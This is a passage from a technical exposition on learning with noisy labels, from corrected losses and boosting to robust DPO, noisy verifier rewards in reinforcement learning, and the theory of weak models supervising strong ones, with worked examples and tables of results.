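If the classifier outputs t = 2 for an example whose true label is positive, the logistic loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is −48.9 if the observed label is positive and 51.1 if it is negative. These labels occur with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, so the corrected loss averages 0.127, matching the logistic loss, but each value is about 50 away from that average. Reducing the typical error of an average to 0.01 takes about (50/0.01)², or 25 million, such examples.

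The correction can also make training harder. Many training methods rely on the loss being convex, so that they can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, may not be convex after correction. The logistic loss stays convex because it curves by the same amount for both labels, so the correction's weights cancel and the curvature doesn't change.

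Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound for classifiers trained on the corrected loss. It depends on how well the class can fit labels chosen by coin tosses, a quantity known as its Rademacher complexity. For linear classifiers with weight vectors no longer than W and inputs no longer than X, this is at most WX/√n after n examples. With equal flip rates and the logistic loss, the main term of the bound limits the excess loss on clean labels to

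4WX / ((1 − 2η)√n).

The factor 1/(1 − 2η) appears because the corrected loss changes up to that many times faster as t changes. To bring this term below s, the learner needs n = 16W²X²/((1 − 2η)²s²) examples, which is again inversely proportional to the squared edge.

The bound also has a term for the confidence δ, which the paper gives as 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with no dependence on the noise. This appears to be an oversight, because the usual proof multiplies this term by the range of the loss, and the correction enlarges that range by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). With that factor included, the number of examples needed still grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

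### Weighting the two kinds of label

The same paper gives a simpler method for unequal flip rates. The learner keeps the ordinary loss but weights mistakes on positive labels by (1 + α − β)/2 and mistakes on negative labels by (1 − α + β)/2. The weighted disagreement rate is then a constant plus (1 − α − β)/2 times the clean error, so the true rule again minimizes it.

In the "handouts" example, positive labels get about 13 times the weight of negative ones. The true rule then has a weighted disagreement of 0.037, compared with 0.046 for the rule that labels every page negative. When the flip rates are equal, the weights are also equal, and this method needs no correction.

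### Experiments with flipped labels

Natarajan and colleagues flipped training labels at chosen rates and measured accuracy on clean test labels. On artificial data that a straight line could separate, training with the corrected logistic loss gave 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped. On data in two banana-shaped groups, an ordinary support vector machine scored 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% flipped.

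They also used six standard datasets, mostly small. The table shows the accuracy of the corrected logistic loss and the share of examples in the larger class, which is the accuracy of always predicting that class. The last column shows the exchange rate applied to all the examples in each dataset, although only part of the dataset was available for training.

| Dataset | Examples | Larger class | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Worth in clean labels, 40% flipped |
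|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 263 | 70.7% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 11 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 65.1% | 76.0% | 65.9% | 31 |
| Thyroid | 215 | 69.8% | 87.8% | 83.1% | 9 |
| German | 1,000 | 70.0% | 71.8% | 67.2% | 40 |
| Heart | 270 | 55.6% | 83.0% | 57.0% | 11 |
| Image | 2,086 | 57.0% | 82.5% | 63.5% | 83 |

With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on four of the six datasets was within three percentage points of always predicting the larger class. We would expect this from the exchange rate, since most of these datasets were equivalent to only a few dozen clean labels. But the shortage of labels doesn't fully explain the results, because a competing method reached 68% on the heart data, 11 points more than the corrected loss. The researchers describe their methods as tolerating moderate to high noise, which these results support more clearly at 20% than at 40%. The researchers didn't test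 rates closer to one half.

### Boosting uses correct labels

Boosting also builds an accurate classifier from rules barely better than chance, and its theory also contains an inverse square. However, it starts from correct labels.

da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, define the strength γ of a weak rule as the share of examples it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. This is the same scale as ρ, so a rule with 51% accuracy has γ = 0.02. Many other boosting papers use γ for half this amount.

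AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains a weak rule, gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong, and repeats. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules. If a rule is wrong on a weighted fraction e of the examples, AdaBoost multiplies the weights of those examples by √((1 − e)/e) and divides the other weights by the same amount. The earlier derivation of the 1/ε bound used the same weights, and this step again multiplies the total weight by 2√(e(1 − e)) = √(1 − γ²).

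Each of n examples starts with a weight of 1, and any example that the final vote gets wrong must still have a weight of at least 1. The vote therefore makes no mistakes on the training examples once the total falls below 1, which happens after about

2 ln(n)/γ²

rounds. With 1,000 examples and rules that are 51% accurate, this is about 35,000 rounds, all using the same 1,000 correct labels.

AdaBoost can't do the same for a fixed set of nearly random labels. Suppose 510 of 1,000 labels are right, and the weak learner returns the true rule in the first round. AdaBoost then increases the weight of the 490 wrongly labelled examples until they count as much as the other 510. The true rule now does no better than chance, so the next rule has to fit some of the wrong labels to beat chance. Natarajan and colleagues note that AdaBoost is very sensitive to label noise, and that Long and Servedio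 proved in 2010 that a broad family of boosting methods based on convex losses is poorly suited to random label flips. More computation can't solve the problem either, because a thousand labels with 51% accuracy carry at most 0.29 bits of information about the true rule.

The number of correct labels that boosting needs can also grow as 1/γ², but for a different reason. A vote of many weak rules can represent far more patterns than one rule can, and the learner needs enough examples to choose among them. The γ-VC dimension measures this richness. It is the size of the largest set of points for which, however we label and weight them, some rule in the class has an edge of at least γ. da Cunha and colleagues show that a version of AdaBoost reaches error ε with order

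(D + ln(1/δ))/ε

correctly labelled examples, where D is the γ-VC dimension at a constant fraction of the original γ.

They also prove that the γ-VC dimension is at most of order d/γ² for a class of VC dimension d. Some classes reach this limit, but the γ-VC dimension can be much smaller for simpler classes. Decision stumps, which compare one attribute with a threshold, have a γ-VC dimension of about √k/γ, ignoring logarithms, when the number of attributes k is less than 1/γ². Halving γ then roughly doubles the number of examples needed, instead of quadrupling it. With label noise, the number of examples grows as 1/ρ² even for a learner choosing between just two rules, so using a simpler class does not slow this growth.

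## Language models trained on labels flipped at a known rate, 2024 to 2026

Natarajan and colleagues tested their corrected loss on small datasets in 2013. Since 2024, researchers have run similar tests on language models. They flip a chosen share of the labels themselves, so the errors are random and the noise rate is known. The theory predicts that training will need about 25 times as much data as with clean labels when the noise rate is 40%, and about 2,500 times as much when it is 49%.

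### Preference pairs

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making it more likely to give the response that a labeller marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by minimising the average of ln(1 + e^(−u)), the logistic loss. Here u is the change since the start of training in the log-odds of the response marked better over the other, multiplied by a constant c that controls how far the model may drift. Flipping a label swaps the two responses and so reverses the sign of u.

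Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the 2013 correction to this loss. Their robust DPO minimises

((1 − η) ln(1 + e^(−u)) − η ln(1 + e^u)) / (1 − 2η) = ln(1 + e^(−u)) − ηu/(1 − 2η).

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the true label. Its extra term pushes the model harder towards the response labelled as better, even when the label is wrong. If the model scores both responses equally, ordinary DPO pushes with a strength of 0.5. With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO pushes with a strength of 2.5. The average push towards the better response is then 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5, the same as with clean labels.

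Ordinary DPO also learns the right order from randomly flipped labels, but with less certainty. With unlimited data and a labeller who is otherwise always right, its loss is lowest at u = ln((1 − η)/η). If c is 0.1, the odds in favour of the better response rise 58-fold when 60% of labels are correct, but only 1.5-fold when 51% are. The correction restores the size of this increase but can't add information to the labels.

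Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the gap in average reward between the trained model and the best possible one. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in k adjustable parameters, the gap after n pairs is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2η)) √(k/n).

Keeping the gap below s therefore takes on the order of k/(s²(1 − 2η)²) pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues state that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many samples as DPO with clean data. The result assumes that the learner knows η and that the starting model's responses are varied enough. For neural networks, their bound on the parameter error has an extra term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

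### Experiments with flipped preferences

The same researchers trained gpt2-large, a small language model, to complete film reviews positively. They used a sentiment classifier to generate the true preferences and flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. Robust DPO reached 0.99 with the flipped labels. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the language model. Flipping labels lowered the result of this method from 0.99 to 0.78, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

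By the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule, 10,000 pairs with 40% flipped are equivalent to 400 clean ones. Robust DPO had reached 0.99 after 200 steps of 16 pairs each, so it had seen at most 3,200 pairs, equivalent to 128 clean ones. The task seems to need so few labels that the noise hardly mattered. The experiment can't show whether the noise multiplied the number of pairs needed by 25, because it used the same number of pairs throughout.

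*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) covers more noise rates. It trains Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on human preferences between chatbot responses from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The table gives reward accuracy, which is how often the trained model ranks two responses in the same order as the label. The second column gives the predicted data requirement as a multiple of the requirement with clean labels. GAPO is the paper's own method.

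| Labels flipped | Predicted data multiple | DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips that depend on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 63.3% | 66.8% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 62.3% | 65.6% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 62.9% | 64.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 6.3 | 58.5% | 62.8% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 25 | 57.0% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Random flips do little damage up to 20% and clearly more at 30% and 40%, which fits how the predicted multiple grows. To test the prediction, we would need to know how accurate DPO is when trained on one twenty-fifth of the data with clean labels. If the rule is right, that accuracy should also be about 57%.

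The last column shows how much the pattern of errors matters. DPO loses 11.6 points when 10% of labels are flipped according to response length, nearly twice as much as when 40% are flipped at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that real preference errors also depend on the example. It cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can lower a model's win rate by 30%.

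The human labels in these datasets contain errors before anyone flips them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results on the Anthropic data by assuming a noise rate of 10%. If that is the true rate and the errors are random, flipping 40% of the labels at random multiplies the edge by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.16, and raises the total noise rate to 42%. Learning still needs 25 times as much data as it would with the original labels.

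Two other papers use similar designs. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) trains Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with flip rates from 0 to 40%. It averages each win rate over ten sets of test responses, each generated with a different random seed. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses flip rates of 0, 20 and 40%. Both papers compare training methods at each rate, but neither measures how much data each rate requires.

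### Checkers that make random mistakes

Language models also learn from automatic checkers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely.

Suppose the checker reverses each verdict with probability η. If r is the true reward, the observed reward averages

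η + (1 − 2η)r.

For each sampled answer, let g be the change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. The training update is the average of g times the difference between the observed reward and a baseline, such as the model's usual reward on that question. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so g averages to zero over the answers the model samples. The constant η and the baseline therefore add nothing to the expected update, which is 1 − 2η times the clean one.

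Flipping labels at rate η multiplies the average update by 1 − 2η but doesn't shrink the random part in the same way. The random part depends on the variance of the observed reward, which is 1/4 with or without flips if the model gets half its answers right. Averaging over n answers divides the random part by √n, so to keep the same ratio of signal to noise, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2η)². When 51% of the labels are correct, that is a 2,500-fold increase.

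Label noise increases the number of answers needed by a larger factor when questions are hard. If only 10% of answers are right, clean rewards have a variance of 0.09, while rewards that are 51% accurate have a variance close to 0.25. The number of answers needed then rises by a factor of about 6,900.

Real checkers often accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected update is then the clean one multiplied by

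J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

This is Blum and Mitchell's edge for unequal flip rates.

### Twice the steps or four times the answers

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how quickly a model learns from such a checker. They study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for a group of answers to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In their analysis, accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. They say training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5, which suggests that the number of steps grows as 1/J rather than 1/J².

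The difference arises because their calculation uses exact averages and leaves out the random part of each update. Halving J halves the progress per step, so the model needs twice as many steps, and the extra steps add more random movement. Keeping the total random movement at its clean-label level takes either twice as many answers per step or half the step size, which doubles the number of steps again. Either way, the model has to sample four times as many answers. At 51% accuracy, it would need 50 times as many steps with 50 times as many answers in each.

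Even without random movement, their equation predicts that learning slows by a factor of two only when half the answers are wrong. As accuracy improves, clean rewards within a group become nearly identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the update. False negatives keep the standard deviation high, so noisy rewards enlarge it less. When we solve the equation for symmetric flips with J = 0.5, reducing wrong answers from 50% to 1% takes about five times as many steps as with clean rewards.

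### Experiments with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming and found that learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the clean run scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so J doesn't capture everything about the errors.

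Gupta and Joshi also describe tests by Lv, who reversed the verdict on every answer to a set share of questions. With verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

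Flipping verdicts on individual answers can do more harm than flipping every verdict in a question's group of answers. In Plesner's experiments, reversing up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group keeps their rewards equal, so the model doesn't change. Flipping one verdict gives that answer a normalised reward of −2.65 and the others +0.38, which strongly discourages a correct answer.

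Training settings also affect the results. El Mansouri found that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and omitted clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the model. Adding clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Cai and colleagues used a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, so J was 0.7 and, by the rule, training should need about twice as many answers. But after they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with these rewards, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Accuracy stayed at 73.9% with clean rewards, and two corrections also prevented the loss.

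One correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides by J. At 51% accuracy, the corrected rewards are 25.5 and −24.5. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, so the researchers subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and don't divide by the group's standard deviation. But subtracting that average also cancels the false-positive rate, so the estimated error rates change only the step size. The benefit therefore probably comes from the changes to normalisation and step size, since the correction extracts no further information from the verdicts.

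### Wrong reference answers

A wrong answer key has a different effect from a flipped verdict. In one of two cases described in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a random number replaces the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The checker rejects almost every response, right or wrong, so the model learns nothing from that question. If 40% of questions have random keys, the other 60% still give correct rewards, so the average J is about 0.6, compared with 0.2 if 40% of verdicts were flipped.

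In the other case, the key is a wrong answer that a model produced, so the checker rewards that mistake whenever the model repeats it. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. One of Cai and colleagues' corrections didn't help even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

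*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines natural errors in software tests that accept some faulty programs. These tests still have a positive J, so faulty programs should not become more common during training, and they didn't in any of the three experimental families. This agrees with the theory on the direction of learning but doesn't measure how many more answers training needs because of the errors.

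### Repeated passes and prior knowledge

None of these experiments varies both the noise rate and the amount of data, so none tests the prediction that the data needed grows with the inverse square of the noise rate's distance from 50%. The preference tests stop at 40%, and Lv's results include no rate between 40% and 50%, where learning is impossible. A direct test at 40% could compare 1,000 clean labels with 25,000 noisy ones. At 49%, it would need 2.5 million noisy labels.

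Those labels would have to be new. Showing a model the same flipped label ten times adds no evidence beyond the first showing and gives the model more chances to memorise the error. Robust DPO is particularly vulnerable to this because the term −ηu/(1 − 2η) keeps falling as u grows. A model that can memorise every pair can lower its loss without limit by becoming ever more certain of the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. The film review experiment made only 1.6 passes through the data (1,000 steps of 16 pairs), too few to test this.

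In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can draw a new random flip each time the model gives an answer, so repeated passes add information. A real checker, however, usually repeats its mistake when it is given the same answer again.

The model's existing abilities can also make noisy training seem to need fewer examples than it does. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can only strengthen answers the model already gives occasionally. Choosing among 1,000 ways of answering that a model already knows takes about 10 bits of information. By the earlier capacity bound, labels with 60% accuracy could supply that with as few as 345 examples, but learning an unfamiliar subject would take far more.

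Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the model can't have learned from them which answers were right. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable improvements.

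## Weak models supervising strong ones, 2023 to 2026

When researchers flip labels themselves, they know that the errors are random. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used labels whose errors came from a real model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. Such systems didn't exist yet, so the team let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable system. The experiment has three steps:

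1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered is the student's improvement over the supervisor, divided by the improvement of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

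The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, and 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. An extra loss term that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students did much worse at predicting preferences. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), stresses that the student could solve hard problems that its supervisor got wrong.

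Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already knows much of what these tasks require, so the supervisor only has to bring that knowledge out. If the supervisor's errors were random, a student with enough labels would close the whole gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. A student may close only half the gap because it had too few labels or because it learned some of the supervisor's mistakes, and more labels would help only in the first case.

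### Disagreement with a fixed supervisor

A trained model usually gives the same answer each time it sees the same input. When it does, no random process corrupts the labels, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The noise rate for any given input is then either 0 or 1, and Angluin and Laird's formula for the disagreement rate needs a correction to cover this case.

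Let err(h) be the clean error of a rule h, and η the share of inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. With two possible labels, h disagrees with the supervisor when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of this is

η + err(h) − 2 Pr(both wrong).

If the errors are independent, Pr(both wrong) is η × err(h), and the formula becomes Angluin and Laird's η + (1 − 2η)err(h). Otherwise, the value depends on how often the errors fall on the same examples.

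The true rule still disagrees with the supervisor at rate η. It therefore beats h only if the supervisor is right on more than half of the inputs where h is wrong. We can call the supervisor's advantage on those inputs its local edge against h:

ρₕ = Pr(supervisor right, given h wrong) − Pr(supervisor wrong, given h wrong).

The disagreement rate is then η + ρₕ × err(h), the 1988 formula with the local edge in place of the average edge.

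High average accuracy doesn't guarantee a positive local edge. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90% of inputs, and a rule h is wrong on 10% of inputs. If the supervisor is wrong on 70% of the inputs where h is wrong, its local edge there is −0.4. The true rule then disagrees with 10% of the labels and h with only 6%, so a student that minimises disagreement will select h. A supervisor with low average accuracy can still have a large positive local edge. One that is right 51% of the time overall might be right on 80% of the inputs where a rival rule is wrong. If that rival is wrong on 5% of inputs, the coin formula gives 17 labels from that region for 95% confidence, or about 340 labels in total.

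The 1/ε bound on the number of labels carries over. Its derivation looks only at examples on which a bad rule and the true rule differ. If we draw one of those at random, the supervisor's label favours the true rule with probability (1 + ρₕ)/2, even though its answer to each input never changes. So if ρ_min is the smallest local edge against any bad rule, and it is positive but small, about

2 ln(N/δ) / (ερ_min²)

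labels are enough for a class of N rules. The most demanding rival is the one with the smallest value of err(h) × ρₕ², which may have a larger local edge but a smaller clean error.

The randomness in this calculation comes entirely from which inputs are drawn, so each label must be for a new input. If ρ_min is zero, the labels can't distinguish the true rule from at least one bad rule. If it is negative, more labels make the student more likely to choose wrongly.

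### Three supervisors with 51% accuracy

Suppose three supervisors each label 51% of emails correctly as spam or not spam. The student again chooses among a million rules, with ε = δ = 0.05.

The first supervisor's errors are scattered so that no rule in the student's class can follow them. The errors may still be fixed for each email, for example if a scrambled version of its text determines whether the label is wrong. With enough possible emails, the local edge is still close to 0.02 against every rival, and 1.68 million labels are enough, the same number as with random flips.

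The second supervisor is wrong about every long email and right about every short one, and 49% of emails are long. One of the student's rules makes the same mistakes, so it matches every label and the local edge against it is −1. With five labels, there is a 97% chance that at least one comes from a long email, in which case the student chooses this rule over the true one. The clean-label bound now measures how fast the student learns to imitate the supervisor. After 336 labels, the student matches the supervisor on at least 95% of emails, so its clean error is at least 44%. After 1.68 million labels, it differs from the supervisor on at most 0.001% of emails.

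The third supervisor is always right about emails from senders it knows, which make up 2% of the total, and guesses about the rest. Its accuracy is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%. The local edge against a rival rule is the share of that rule's errors that involve known senders, which is 0.02 if the errors are spread evenly. If a rule is wrong only about unknown senders, the local edge against it is zero, and no number of this supervisor's labels will eliminate it.

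| Supervisor | Smallest local edge | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Errors look random to the student | 0.02 | 1.68 million |
| Always wrong about long emails | −1 | No number |
| Knows 2% of senders, rivals err evenly | 0.02 | 1.68 million |
| Knows 2% of senders, a rival errs only elsewhere | 0 | No number |

### When discarding labels pays

The third supervisor may know which senders it knows. The student could then keep those labels and discard the guesses. The exchange rate between noisy datasets tells us when a choice like this pays. A batch of m labels with edge ρ is worth about mρ² clean labels. If the student keeps a share s of them, and the kept labels have edge ρ′, they are worth smρ′². Filtering therefore pays when

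sρ′² > ρ².

Here s is 0.02 and ρ′ is 1, so the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0004. This makes the labels 50 times as useful. The 1/ε bound reduces the number of labels needed even further, because it requires only 336 clean labels. To collect that many, the supervisor has to label about 16,800 emails instead of 1.68 million.

Filtering doesn't help when the discarded labels are nearly as good as the kept ones. Suppose half the labels are 80% accurate and the other half 70%. Together they have an edge ρ of 0.5, so ρ² is 0.25. Keeping only the better half gives 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18, so the student would lose more than a quarter of the information. Keeping all the labels but giving the better ones more weight would raise the value from 0.25 to 0.26.

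The calculation assumes that the kept labels are as relevant to the whole task as the discarded ones. In the example, the kept labels cover only emails from known senders, so the student can reach 5% error on those emails and still be wrong about all the others. Filtering doesn't cause this, because the discarded guesses carried no information about the other 98% of emails. But if those guesses had been even 51% accurate, filtering would have removed the student's only evidence about most of its task.

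### Mistakes that the student can't copy cheaply

A student can do well on inputs without reliable labels if errors on those inputs would also lead to errors on reliably labelled ones. Lang and colleagues develop this idea into a theory that distinguishes two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than its supervisor on the inputs the supervisor labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on inputs the supervisor did not label.

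One example is a supervisor that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that scores each word separately can match this supervisor perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then repeats every mistake and cannot classify documents that contain neither word. A student trained on the same labels, but using a pretrained representation of sentence meaning, improves on the supervisor and does reasonably well on the unlabelled documents.

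The theory explains this with neighbours, which are similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same text. A good student should usually give neighbours the same answer. If a wrongly labelled document has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can't copy the mistake without also getting many of those neighbours wrong. The theory therefore requires wrongly labelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition Lang and colleagues call (c, q)-expansion. If a set contains a fraction p of all wrongly labelled inputs, and p is greater than q, the set's neighbours must include more than a fraction cp of all correctly labelled inputs.

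We can work out what c has to be for a positive local edge. Take the inputs of one true class, of which the supervisor mislabels a share α. Suppose the student copies a share u of these mistakes, with u above q, and always gives neighbours the same answer. It is then wrong on αu of the class where the supervisor is also wrong, and on more than (1 − α)cu where the supervisor is right. The second amount is larger whenever

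c ≥ α/(1 − α).

If the supervisor mislabels 30% of the class, c must be at least 0.43. At 49%, c must be at least 0.96, so nearly every group of mistakes needs an almost equally large share of correctly labelled neighbours. A supervisor whose errors follow a pattern therefore becomes much harder to correct as its accuracy approaches one half, apart from any increase in the number of labels needed.

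Earlier theories of this kind assumed that the student gives every neighbour the same answer. Lang and colleagues assume only that it does so for most neighbours on average, which is more realistic for neural networks. They also show how to check expansion from a finite sample and report evidence that it holds on real data, though they describe those experiments as limited in scope. Their theorem includes Blum and Mitchell's co-training result as a special case. It also avoids a weakness of an older bound. In the two-word example, the older bound limits the student's error on labelled documents to 4α(1 − α). When 10% of the labels are wrong, this allows an error of 36%, so the older bound can't explain why a student would do better than its labels.

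### From 75 weak labels to 20,000

Expansion describes which rules would be good to learn, but a neural network may not find them in training. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse the training process itself. They mention earlier work by Wu and Sahai (2024), who studied a supervisor and student that both fit their training labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises or does no better than random guessing.

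Oh and colleagues consider inputs made of two signals and a patch of random noise. Easy signals directly indicate the label. Hard signals can appear with either sign, so a linear model, which adds up a score for each patch, can't use them. In their simulation, 40% of inputs contain only easy signals, 30% only hard ones, and 30% one of each. The linear supervisor trains on 5,000 correctly labeled inputs and reaches 85.1% accuracy. It is right on almost every input with an easy signal and guesses on the 30% without one.

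This supervisor resembles the one that knows some senders, but its reliable labels cover 70% of inputs and include many with a hard signal. The student is a small neural network that can represent hard signals. If we count only the inputs that contain one, three quarters of their labels are right, so the student can learn what hard signals mean from a supervisor that can't use them. What happens next depends on the number of weak labels:

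- With 75 labels, the student fits all of them, and its accuracy on new inputs stays close to the supervisor's.
- With 2,000, it also fits the labels closely, mistakes included, but ends up more accurate than the supervisor on new inputs.
- With 20,000, it becomes almost perfect on new inputs early in training, then gets worse as training continues.

The change from the first outcome to the second happens at a number of labels proportional to

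σ⁴D / (b²v⁴),

where σ is the strength of the noise, D the size of each patch, v the strength of the hard signals and b the share of inputs with both kinds of signal. With the simulation's values, this comes to about 150, leaving out an unknown constant. The share b enters as an inverse square for much the same reason as the edge does. The useful signal from n labels grows as nb, and the interference from memorised noise grows as √n. Halving the share of inputs that connect easy signals to hard ones therefore quadruples the number of weak labels needed.

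With 20,000 labels, the student at its best point in training answers every training example correctly, so it disagrees with every wrong label. The minimum-disagreement rule would instead select a student that has memorised the wrong labels. Stopping early avoids this memorisation, because the network learns the signals before it memorises individual examples. Oh and colleagues prove that a good stopping point exists, but their evidence for the later decline comes only from experiments. They add that Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern when predicting preferences and on some language datasets.

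They also tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether both digits were odd or both even. They made the digits 4 to 9 very faint to serve as hard signals, and surrounded each digit with random noise.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
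| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students that train to the end. These are averages over five runs, and the student's accuracy typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the fall after 1,500 labels is only suggestive.

### When more labels make the student worse

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) find a limit on how many labels are useful, even without early stopping. The supervisor and student are both linear models that predict a number using p adjustable weights. The supervisor learns from n noisy examples, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs. Both use the smallest weights that fit their data exactly.

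When m is at least p, the predictions determine all the weights, and the student copies its supervisor exactly. When m is smaller, the student learns only the part of the supervisor's formula that can be recovered from the m predictions. This can help if inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The student then mostly learns the high-variation directions and, under the right conditions, loses more of the supervisor's error than of the true signal. If inputs vary equally in all directions, it loses the same proportion of both and can't improve on the supervisor.

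In one simulation, the models had 400 weights and the supervisor was trained on 200 examples. The student did worse than the supervisor with fewer than about 17 weak labels and better with more, but the advantage disappeared at 400 labels. When the variation was more concentrated in a few directions, the student needed about 38 labels to do better than the supervisor. When the supervisor's training data was noisier, the student did better with fewer than 3 labels and again from about 29.

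Zeinalpour and Najafi also give the student more capacity than its supervisor. Each model sees the inputs through its own set of random features, and the number of features limits what it can express. In one of their examples, inputs have 400 dimensions, the supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320. Their formulas imply that the student does better than its supervisor with about 45 to 143 weak labels and with more than about 650, but worse in between. In the first range, the student has too few labels to learn the supervisor's errors. Above about 650, the student's limited number of features prevents it from learning them, and more labels only make its estimates more precise.

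Angluin and Laird's theorem shows that more labels bring a student closer to the truth if each label has a new, independent error. These results don't meet that condition, so they don't contradict the theorem. Here, the only random errors are in the data that trained the supervisor, or in its choice of features. Once training ends, those errors are fixed, and every weak label is the exact output of the same imperfect formula. More labels reveal that formula more precisely. In the first model, the student can also represent the formula exactly, just as the spam filter's student could represent "wrong about long emails". The results also concern squared errors in numerical predictions, so the noise rate and the edge don't apply to them directly.

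It isn't yet clear how often large language models reach the point where more weak labels do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which student models trained on too many labels from another language model began to overfit to it. Burns and colleagues warn that copying a supervisor's mistakes may become a greater problem in future. Their large models had probably not learned features that would help them imitate a small model's mistakes, but a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so could easily represent its supervisor's errors.

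### Learning which labels to trust

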